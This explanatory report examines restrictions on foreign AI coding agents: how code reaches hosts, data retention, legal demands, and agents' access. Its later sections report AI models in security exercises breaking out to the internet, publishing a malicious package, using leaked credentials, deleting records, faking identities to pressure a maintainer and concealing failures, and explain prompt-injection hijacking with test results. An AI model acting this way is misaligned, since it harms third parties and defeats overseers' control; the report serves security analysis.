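# Corporate and National Restrictions on Foreign AI Coding Agents as Security Policy

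## Hosted coding agents and the kinds of restriction placed on them

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. In a hosted coding agent, the model runs on servers outside the user's organisation. Claude Code, made by the US company Anthropic, normally works this way, as do Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot.

A developer who uses a hosted coding agent sends parts of an employer's code to another company, often in another country, and lets the agent act on the machine with the developer's permissions. Some firms and governments have responded with rules based on the tool's origin. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, reportedly barred its staff from using Claude Code in July 2026, and several governments ban the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from official devices. Anthropic, which makes Claude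 Code, refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. The parts of an agent can come from different countries, so the effect of such a rule depends on which part it covers.

### One task, from request to finished change

Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works* gives the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent runs the project's tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it can repeat the cycle. The developer does not have to name any files, but can interrupt at any point and can set the tool to ask before each edit or command.

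A hosted coding agent divides its work between a client and a model. The client runs on the developer's machine and sends the model the developer's request, the project's standing instructions and some context. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as opening a file or running a command. The client carries out the call and sends back the result, and the model produces the next call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core logic of the company's own client. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, usually leaving the developer with a set of changed files to review.

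The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same process formally. An agent starts from a task prompt and takes a series of actions, and the environment responds to each one, for example with the contents of a file or the output of a command. The model generates each action from the prompt and all earlier actions and responses. A file that the agent opened at the fourth step is therefore still part of the model's input at the tenth, unless the client has summarized the history by then. With a hosted model, the client sends this input to a third party's servers.

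A short request can require a lot of work. In an internal benchmark the Cursor team built from its own engineers' coding sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long and the median solution changes 181 lines of code.

### Client, model and host

The client and the model are separate products, even when one company sells both. Anthropic and OpenAI each call the client a "harness", the layer around the model that supplies tools and manages the model's input. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI's Codex client can work with other companies' models because it communicates with them through an open interface.

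The host is the organisation whose servers receive the requests and run the model, and there may be more than one. According to an undated and probably older version of Cursor's *Security* page, a request goes first to Cursor's servers on Amazon's cloud, where Cursor assembles the prompt, and then to the company that runs the chosen model. Requests still go through Cursor first when customers supply their own OpenAI account key.

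GitHub Copilot is a US client that can use a Chinese model on US servers. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, added the model, Kimi K2.7 Code, in July 2026 (*Kimi K2.7 now available for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, 2026). Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, releases it as an open-weight model, meaning that the parameters are public and anyone with enough hardware can run it. GitHub states in its model-hosting documentation that it and Microsoft ran the model on servers in the United States and did not send customers' prompts or the model's responses to the original developer. GitHub also warned that the model might be less aligned than others in Copilot, with a higher risk of harmful output, and advised customers to run their own evaluations before enabling it.

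GitHub set October 2, 2026 as the retirement date for Kimi K2.7 Code and suggested Kimi K3 as the replacement (GitHub, 2026). K3 runs on Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts models for others, but GitHub did not name the hosting country in its announcement (GitHub, 2026). An administrator who had approved the older model because it ran on Microsoft's US servers would have had to check where K3 was hosted.

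### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its Chinese component was harder to see. The company launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 and presented it as evidence of its own research, without disclosing that the model was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and saw an outgoing request whose model identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl".

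Moonshot confirmed the connection in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor also confirmed the connection, and its technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the base model.

How Chinese Cursor's Composer models are depends on the measure. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, put the base model's share of Composer 2's total computing at about a quarter. For the later Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi model, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the computing to Cursor's own training. On Cursor's internal benchmark, that extra training raised the score substantially, from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing real software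 bugs in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, only slightly more than Kimi's 73.0 if one uses Moonshot's own figure.

Cursor has since announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company, and the product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. In early December, its website still offered Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi.

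### What "foreign" can mean

A rule against foreign coding agents can use at least four tests, and they give different answers for the same product.

**Place of incorporation** is the easiest criterion to check and the easiest for a company to arrange. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, is Singaporean by incorporation. Ant Financial and ByteDance have used such subsidiaries, along with cloud services and private network connections, to get round Anthropic's restrictions, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

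**Ownership**, the test in Anthropic's terms, gives the opposite result because the parent is Chinese. But ownership can be partial, and it can change. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, hold stakes in Moonshot, whose model is part of a well-known American coding product.

**Server location** determines which country's authorities can most directly reach the machines that receive the code. Cursor's older security page lists servers for its custom models in the United States, Tokyo and Europe. A reply about an earlier Composer model on the company's user forum lists the United States, Canada and Iceland. Neither source is dated precisely enough to show which list is current, so a customer who needs US-only servers would want the locations specified in a contract.

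**Model origin** is the remaining test, and suppliers' assurances often do not address it. Cursor promises in a newer, shorter version of its *Security* page that it keeps no infrastructure in China and uses no subprocessors (outside companies that handle customers' data) headquartered there. Cursor could keep both promises while using a model built on Kimi, because the company that trained Kimi handles no customer data when someone else runs the published weights.

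A model's origin may still matter. In *Composer 1 LLM security*, a customer named Shawn asked whether Composer 1 derived from a Chinese model and whether such a model might write exploitable code even if no source code left the company. The forum reply covered server locations, certifications and privacy settings, and referred questions about provenance to the sales team. Shawn then asked again. The exchange is not evidence that any Chinese model writes exploitable code, but it shows that hosting a model domestically can address concerns about where data goes without addressing concerns about what the model produces.

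The results of all four tests also depend on who applies them. For a company in Frankfurt, Copilot with an OpenAI model is foreign under all four.

### Who imposes restrictions, and on what

A user-side restriction is a rule by a firm or government that stops its own people from using a tool. A supplier-side restriction is a rule by the supplier, or the supplier's government, that stops certain customers from using it. The table gives one example for each of these four parties. The date in the first row comes from TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*.

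| Who imposes it | Example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Using firm (user side) | Alibaba reportedly barred staff from Claude Code from July 10, 2026 and told them to delete Claude models | Client and model |
| Using firm's or agency's government (user side) | In February 2025 Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Client and host, identified by owner |
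| Supplier (supplier side) | Anthropic's terms rule out sales to companies under Chinese control | Owner of the customer |
| Supplier's government (supplier side) | In January 2025 the US issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models; it dropped the rule that May, before most requirements applied | Model |

Each of these restrictions leaves some form of access open. A ban on Claude Code alone would cover the client but not the Claude models, which GitHub also offers in Copilot, on servers that Amazon, Google and Anthropic run. That may be why Alibaba's reported order also covers the models. If a Chinese company publishes its weights, an order against its apps and web services doesn't stop an American host from running the same model under another name. The US export rule concerned copies of the weights, which a customer abroad doesn't receive by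 sending requests to a model on American servers.

Firms can also restrict a single model while keeping the client. GitHub keeps both Kimi models off for business customers until an administrator enables them, and recommends reviewing security, compliance and data governance first. Cursor promises not to send requests to any model on a customer's blocklist. The blocklist matters because selecting one model does not exclude the others. Cursor warns on its older security page that a request may go to OpenAI even when the developer has selected an Anthropic model, for example to summarise a conversation.

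A rule about model origin also depends on someone disclosing the origin. If a firm had barred Chinese models in early March 2026, Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 would have given it no reason to bar that model.

### From chatbots to agents

Company bans on AI tools are older than coding agents, and at first they had little to do with the supplier's nationality. In May 2023 Bloomberg reported that Samsung had barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices, after engineers put internal source code into the chatbot. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had restricted ChatGPT and also Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as the developer typed. Both tools came from American suppliers, and Apple was worried about confidential material leaving the company, regardless of who received it.

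With a chatbot, the employee decides what to paste in and copies any useful answer back by hand. An agent can do both itself, using tools that, according to Anthropic's guide, let Claude read and edit files, run commands, search the web and connect to outside services. Once a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, it has access to the files there, the recent history of changes and any command the developer could type. The agent can therefore send material outside the company that no employee selected, and change a system before anyone has read the model's output.

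Firms and governments that restrict foreign coding agents give three main reasons. Source code and other confidential material may reach the supplier or a state with legal power over the supplier. The agent has an employee's access, so a flaw in the client, a hostile instruction hidden in a file or a deliberate act by the supplier could do damage inside the company's systems. And a company that has organised its work around a foreign agent may lose access at short notice if the supplier or its government withdraws it.

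## How source code reaches an outside supplier

The amount of source code that reaches the supplier of a hosted coding agent depends on the client and the task. What happens to it afterwards depends on the developer's plan and the laws that apply to the host.

### What the client sends

According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, encrypted in transit. The prompts include whatever the agent has gathered, which can be material the developer did not expect to send. For example, a search may return lines from unrelated files, and a failing test might print a customer's record. Encryption stops outsiders on the network from reading this material, but the model's host has to decrypt it before the model can use it.

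Passwords and keys can reach the supplier the same way. Coding agents read a project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* reports that these files increasingly contain live keys, which then enter the model's input. Many projects also keep passwords in a configuration file called .env. Knostic, which sells a product to prevent such leaks, advises developers to move that file out of the project folder and add rules that forbid the agent from reading it. It warns that the rules are not guaranteed to work.

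Some clients upload code before anyone asks a question. Cursor's older security page describes an optional index of the whole codebase. The client uploads the files in small chunks, and Cursor's servers convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets the agent search by meaning. Cursor then discards the plain text and keeps the embeddings with some details about the files. Researchers have reconstructed text from embeddings in some settings, although embeddings are not readable code themselves. Claude Code's web version copies the full repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages.

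The client sends telemetry separately. Anthropic says that its usage metrics contain no code or file paths, and that error reports go to an outside company, Sentry. Both are normally on when the client connects directly to Anthropic and off when it reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. With any of these connections, the client also sends Anthropic a site's hostname before the agent fetches a page from it, unless the developer disables this check. If a developer uses the feedback command, the client sends the whole conversation, including any code in it, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. These details all come from Anthropic, and the dispute over a hidden user check in Claude Code showed why a customer might also want to inspect the traffic.

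### How much of a codebase one session exposes

Suppose a hypothetical company has 500,000 lines of code. At about 10 tokens a line (a token is the unit of text a model processes, often a short word or part of one), that is about 5 million tokens. If the agent reads 200 files of 300 lines each in one long session, the client sends 60,000 lines, or about 600,000 tokens, which is 12% of the code.

That count includes each line once, since the host gets no new code when the client resends earlier material.

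Additional sessions expose new code. If every session read an independent random 12% of the lines, ten sessions would cover about 72% of the codebase (1 − 0.88¹⁰) and twenty would cover about 92%. Coverage would grow more slowly in practice because real sessions cluster around the files people are working on. A busy team could still plausibly send most of its active code within a month, and a host that kept requests for 30 days would then hold most of that code at once.

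The percentage is also a poor guide to the damage, because a single file with a trading algorithm or a signing key could matter more than the rest of the codebase.

### What the host keeps and whether it trains on it

The same client can fall under very different terms, depending on the account. On Anthropic's consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), users decide whether the company may train new models on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes an exception to the user's choice: if the company's systems flag a conversation for safety review, it may use that conversation to train the models that help enforce its rules.

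OpenAI's consumer terms have long allowed training on users' content unless the user switches it off. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its privacy policy of early 2025 that it stored personal data on servers in China and could use what people typed to improve its technology. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, makes a code editor called Trae. The security firm Unit 221B studied Trae in March 2025 and found no public commitment by ByteDance to limit how it used the editor's data (*Unveiling Trae*). Both Chinese companies may have changed their terms since.

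Business terms are stricter. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code unless they send feedback or otherwise give permission, and its standard retention period is 30 days. OpenAI trains on business data only if the customer opts in. Qualifying customers can set their own retention period and hold their own encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The DeepSeek policy and the Trae study do not show what either Chinese supplier promises business customers, so a firm would need equivalent limits in its own contract.

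Both US companies also offer some business customers zero data retention, meaning the host processes a request and does not store the prompt or the response afterwards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that the company's staff cannot review this content.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic may still keep data where the law requires it, and may keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag a policy violation. The employer's agreement also does not cover sessions where a developer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account. Code from those sessions may instead fall under the consumer terms, which allow five-year retention. Administrators can force the client to accept only company logins.

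In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic began requiring retention for its most capable models. It keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that someone planning a cyberattack can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. The company says it did not introduce the policy to train on business data.

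Customers, including American ones, objected to the new data retention requirement. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of it, according to a report by The Verge relayed in Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft and Anthropic are both US companies, and the reason for the restriction had nothing to do with nationality. At the same time, GitHub (2026) offered the model in Copilot and told customers that it required data retention, unlike the other Claude models there.

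The two suppliers then tried to combine monitoring with confidentiality. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system OpenAI previewed in August, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the traffic but send any warnings to the customer's staff.

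Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November 2026, still lists 30-day data retention as the default. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention on the Fable models, for internal business use, while the new system rolls out. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates this change.

### Leaks that researchers have measured

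The clearest evidence of tools sending code without the developer's knowledge concerns two unofficial add-ons. In January 2026, Koi Security examined two AI extensions for Microsoft's VS Code editor, "ChatGPT - 中文版" ("Chinese version") and ChatMoss. Both worked as advertised. For autocomplete they sent about 20 lines around the cursor, which such a feature needs. But Koi found three other functions in the code:

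- One captured the full contents of every file the developer opened, and did so again after each edit.
- One let the server collect up to 50 files from the project at any time. In the illustrative codebase above, a single collection would take 15,000 lines, or 3% of the code.
- One loaded four commercial analytics packages in an invisible frame, to profile the user.

The extensions sent the files to servers in China without users' knowledge or consent, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported.

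Koi established that the extensions contained working code for covert collection. It also said that 1.5 million developers had their workspaces harvested, but that figure is the combined number of installs, and one person can install an extension on several machines. Koi did not publish a count of the files taken, identify who read them, or show any involvement by the Chinese state. Banning only well-known Chinese AI brands would not have protected a company, since the larger extension had ChatGPT in its name and came from Microsoft's official marketplace.

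The published evidence about Trae is weaker. Unit 221B intercepted the traffic of one Mac version and recorded connections to at least five ByteDance domains, even when nobody was using the editor. The client sent a device identifier that persisted across installations. Unit 221B describes a transmission about every 30 seconds, but the gaps in its published log range from about 35 to 86 seconds. Unit 221B located the servers in the United States and Singapore. Their addresses belong to Akamai, which relays traffic for other companies, so they do not show where ByteDance stored the data.

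Unit 221B also saw complete files moving through two channels, but both ran between programs on the same computer. It could not establish whether the telemetry carried any of that content to ByteDance, because the outgoing data was compressed or encrypted. A developer who posts as segfault22 reported in *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork* that turning telemetry off did not stop the traffic and made the transmissions more frequent. The two studies are good grounds for distrusting Trae's privacy controls at the time, but neither shows that ByteDance was secretly collecting codebases.

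The largest of these counts concerns Claude Code and covers secrets that became public, rather than secrets sent to the supplier. If a developer approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the client can save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The developer may later publish the project with that file inside.

The security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, and 1,122 of them (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). The secrets included 379 database passwords and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud. Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to a public server's address. An AI reviewer also had to agree. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets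 worked, but one company confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it included older versions of the file, shared settings files and conversation logs, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

Secrets accumulate as people use the tool. About one in ten files larger than 8 KB held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes (Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*). Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. Two widely used free tools that scan for secrets both missed 215 of the 1,122 files (Heaton (2026), in *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?*). Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company was considering a feature to remove secrets from the file.

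Lakera, another security firm, had already found the same file in packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It scanned about 46,500 packages and found 428 copies, 33 of which (about one in 13) contained live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That share is much higher than Apiiro's, but the two firms searched different places and used different tests.

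This flaw would expose an American company's passwords as readily as a Chinese company's. But it also shows that the supplier's access can include passwords, because the host had already processed any password that the model wrote into a command.

Other coding tools may add to the problem. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a study by the security firm GitGuardian, which found that in 2025 AI-assisted changes on public GitHub leaked secrets at about twice the rate of human developers' changes. The comparison does not separate the tools' effects from their users' habits.

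### Legal power to demand the code

None of these leak studies traced code to a government. Officials who restrict foreign tools often worry about a different route, in which a state orders the host to hand over the data it holds.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law does not require a court to approve these requests. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends, partly because the law does not define the help and partly because Article 8 requires the agencies to protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The Chinese government says it does not require companies to break local law by handing over data located abroad.

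The United States has two main legal powers to obtain hosted code. One comes from the CLOUD Act of 2018 and applies to criminal investigations. With a warrant or other legal order, US authorities can require a communications or cloud provider to produce data in its possession, custody or control, even if the servers are in another country. The provider can challenge the order in court.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government compel US providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the country for intelligence purposes. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve each target. Congress grants the power for limited periods, so customers have to check its current status.

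Section 702 allows the US government to target an engineer at Alibaba in Hangzhou if officials expect to obtain foreign intelligence. A 2022 executive order barred US agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but it allowed collection for national security, which could cover much of a large Chinese cloud company's work. Chinese concern about American hosts therefore has a legal basis comparable to that of Western concern about Chinese hosts. US law provides more court supervision than Chinese law, but for a foreign target under section 702, much of that supervision is general rather than specific to the target.

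There is little public evidence that the United States or China has used these powers to demand data. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, but said that this had never happened. TikTok has said that Chinese authorities never asked it for European users' data and that it never gave them any. Outsiders cannot readily check either statement, because both countries can require a company to keep intelligence requests secret. Neither statement was specifically about coding agents. A firm can reasonably treat a legal demand as a risk, but there is no good public estimate of how likely one is.

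The longer a supplier keeps prompts, the more data a demand could produce. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule brings safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility", and notes that a White House order on sharing models with the government uses the same period. The match is weak evidence because the order covers models, not customers' code. Forrester's broader concern is sounder, because a host could disclose any prompts it has kept during those 30 days.

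### What the alternatives to a ban protect

A company can protect its code without banning a tool, but each method covers only part of the code's route from the developer's disk to the supplier.

| Measure | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-retention contract | Most storage after the response | The host still reads each request |
| Monitoring data in the customer's own cloud | The supplier's stored copy of that data | The host still reads each request |
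| Regional hosting | Routine storage or processing in another country | Access by a foreign parent company or its government |
| Confidential computing | Reading by the host's administrators during processing | Flaws in the hardware or in the software it protects |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Sending prompts to an outside host | The client's telemetry and web requests |

A zero-retention contract mainly limits the damage from a later breach or a demand for old records. It gives less protection against a surveillance order that covers future traffic, because the host must still process each new request in readable form. The customer must also take the supplier's word that it has deleted the data. Storing the monitoring records under the customer's own encryption keys gives better evidence of how they are handled, but the model still runs outside the customer's systems.

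Choosing a familiar cloud company may not change who handles the code. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon is the data processor for Claude on its Bedrock service, but Anthropic remains the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. An American provider also remains subject to the CLOUD Act when it stores a European customer's code on a server in Frankfurt.

Chinese ownership raises a similar problem. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China, including by giving staff there remote access. TikTok had stored most of the data outside China, but it told the regulator that it had found some on Chinese servers, contrary to its earlier statements. The case concerned personal data, but the same kind of remote access could expose source code on a server in Singapore.

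Confidential computing is meant to protect code at the step that contracts leave unprotected. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area. The customer's client can request a hardware-signed record of the software running there and refuse to send code if the record is wrong. This makes it harder for the host's administrators to read the prompts. But researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted keys from such systems, and the host, or a government that can give it orders, has that access.

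A company can avoid using an outside host by running an open-weight model on its own servers. A German manufacturer could run a Chinese model this way without sending any prompts to the Chinese developer. The company pays for the hardware and the staff to run it, and usually gives up some capability, since the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. It also needs to check where the client sends data. If its developers used Claude Code with another company's model, for example, the client could still send the hostnames of web pages to Anthropic. Blocking the client's outside connections would prevent this, but would also disable features that need the internet.

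Not every company has all of these choices. Anthropic bans sales to Chinese-controlled companies, so Alibaba could not get a zero-retention contract from it. Alibaba's staff could reach Claude only through routes that Anthropic had not authorised, and if a route passed through a reseller's relay, the reseller could read the code too. Alibaba can still self-host, since it develops its own open-weight models, the Qwen family.

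## What a coding agent can do with an employee's access

A coding agent sends code to a host and also acts on the developer's machine, normally under the developer's account. On many company laptops, that account can install software from public registries and publish new versions of the company's packages. If the developer can delete a customer database, the agent usually can too.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

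Security teams call someone who already has valid credentials and network access an "insider." Firewalls and login checks do little to stop insiders, and the same is true of a coding agent, because its commands come from a known laptop and use an employee's keys. Unless the company gives agents their own accounts, server logs will record the agent's actions under the developer's name.

Egan and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly told the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that trust is the core challenge of agent security. They added that many of the underlying questions are not new.

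A coding agent differs from an employee with the same access in several ways. An employee who finds a note in a file asking for the company's passwords will wonder who wrote it, while an agent may simply follow the instruction. Fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains people but has no obvious effect on a model. A dishonest employee usually harms one company, but thousands of companies use the same model at once, so a single weakness can recur in all of them.

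Some differences between an agent and an employee favour the employer. A company can confine an agent to one folder, cut off its internet access or stop it halfway through a command. Investigators with access to the model can also rerun a session from a chosen point with one detail changed, to see whether the model takes the same step again.

An agent can misuse its access in four ways. It can exceed its task without an attacker, an outsider can hijack it, someone can tamper with the client or an update, or training can leave the model with harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

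### When an agent exceeds its task

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, examining four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Each prompt included a fictional target, a secret to retrieve, and a statement that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were also running without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. The cases covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

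Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5. Over about 1,880 actions, the model reached the internet, looked for ways to register an account, and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

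In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic tested whether this explained its behaviour. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the session on its own, and the copies labelled 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. In the original session, the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way in its reasoning. When the researchers added signs that the targets were real, the model mentioned that they might be real more often but acted much as before. Explicitly stating that a host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

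In another experiment relevant to companies that rely on written rules to control their agents, Anthropic inserted a message that limited the task to named systems. When the message was the last thing in the model's input, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When one model turn followed the message, it stopped in 55%, and when three turns followed, 40%. A coding agent reads its project's standing rules at the start of a session that may last for hundreds of turns. Those rules differ from Anthropic's message in wording and position, so the percentages do not apply to them, but permissions that the operating system enforces do not weaken as a session gets longer.

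Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional one, but attacked it anyway, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but continued in most reruns.

These findings come from Anthropic, which made the models and has already revised its account once. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. In September, the company said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it disclosed a fourth case that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. METR, an independent evaluation group, has an agreement to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

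Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published a comparable rate for everyday programming.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw similar behaviour in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua, seven models made 122 runs, and the institute found 19 actions clearly outside the exercise in 10 of the runs (about 8%). Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

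In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer noticed and refused. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that the test conditions did not represent normal use. Xinhua's headline stressed that the models were American, but its report does not break down the runs by model, so the counts cannot be used to rank them.

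Chinese models have also gone beyond their instructions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes Chinese agents that got around restrictions and concealed failures. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the public internet during a US start-up's security test, and that the parties disputed whether the model or the test's configuration was to blame. Anthropic had faced the same question about its own cases.

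An agent can exceed its task without anyone attacking the company. A difficult task and too much access may be enough. Records of the agent's commands and outgoing connections would reveal this more reliably than the model's own explanation, which in the Mythos 5 case misled one of the monitors Anthropic tested afterwards. On present evidence, a buyer can infer little about this risk from the supplier's country, because both American and Chinese models have exceeded their tasks and no published test compares how often they do so in normal coding.

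### Agent hijacking

Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. When the text makes an agent act for the attacker, this is called agent hijacking. Prompt injection works because the model receives the developer's request and the contents of a file as parts of one long input. The model is trained to weigh them differently, but nothing in the input strictly separates them.

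A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, documentation and code. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that malicious files could exploit two of Amazon's coding tools. The user had to have a chat session open and give the tool access to the file. Certain commands could then run without human confirmation, and invisible characters could hide them.

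An attacker can often try many times at little cost. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). With 300 attempts, it is about 95%. A model that resists 99 attacks out of 100 is therefore poor protection if an attacker can put text in hundreds of places.

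Real attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI's researchers repeated each attack 25 times in early experiments, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, two would have been enough to reach about 82%, and 25 would have made success almost certain. The attacks evidently kept failing on some tasks however often they were repeated, but succeeded within a few tries on others.

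Attackers can also raise p by improving their methods. In the same experiments, CAISI found that attacks designed for the model under test succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for existing attacks. CAISI later ran a public competition with UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan, in which participants successfully attacked every model at least once.

To hijack a coding agent, an outsider must place text where the agent will read it. A defender might notice a command unrelated to the developer's request, or an unexpected connection to an outside server. The supplier's country doesn't affect who can plant the text, but it could matter indirectly if one country's models were easier to hijack.

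### CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, has tested that possibility. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models.

NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

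The risk also depends on the success rates behind a ratio like this and on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success against the US models and a 12% chance against DeepSeek's, an attacker making independent attempts would need about 69 tries for an even chance of success against the US models and about six against DeepSeek's. The US models would be safer, but a persistent attacker could still succeed against them.

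Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also went well beyond the data when he said in the announcement that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three models, all from one Chinese company.

By contrast, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of its test attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a more recent Chinese model. The evaluators ran agents in a simulated office workspace and hid the attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. They used four malicious tasks and chose the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each model and situation.

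CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. The test used one malicious task and five independent runs. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. A company that rejected every Chinese model because of the DeepSeek result would ignore a large difference between Chinese models.

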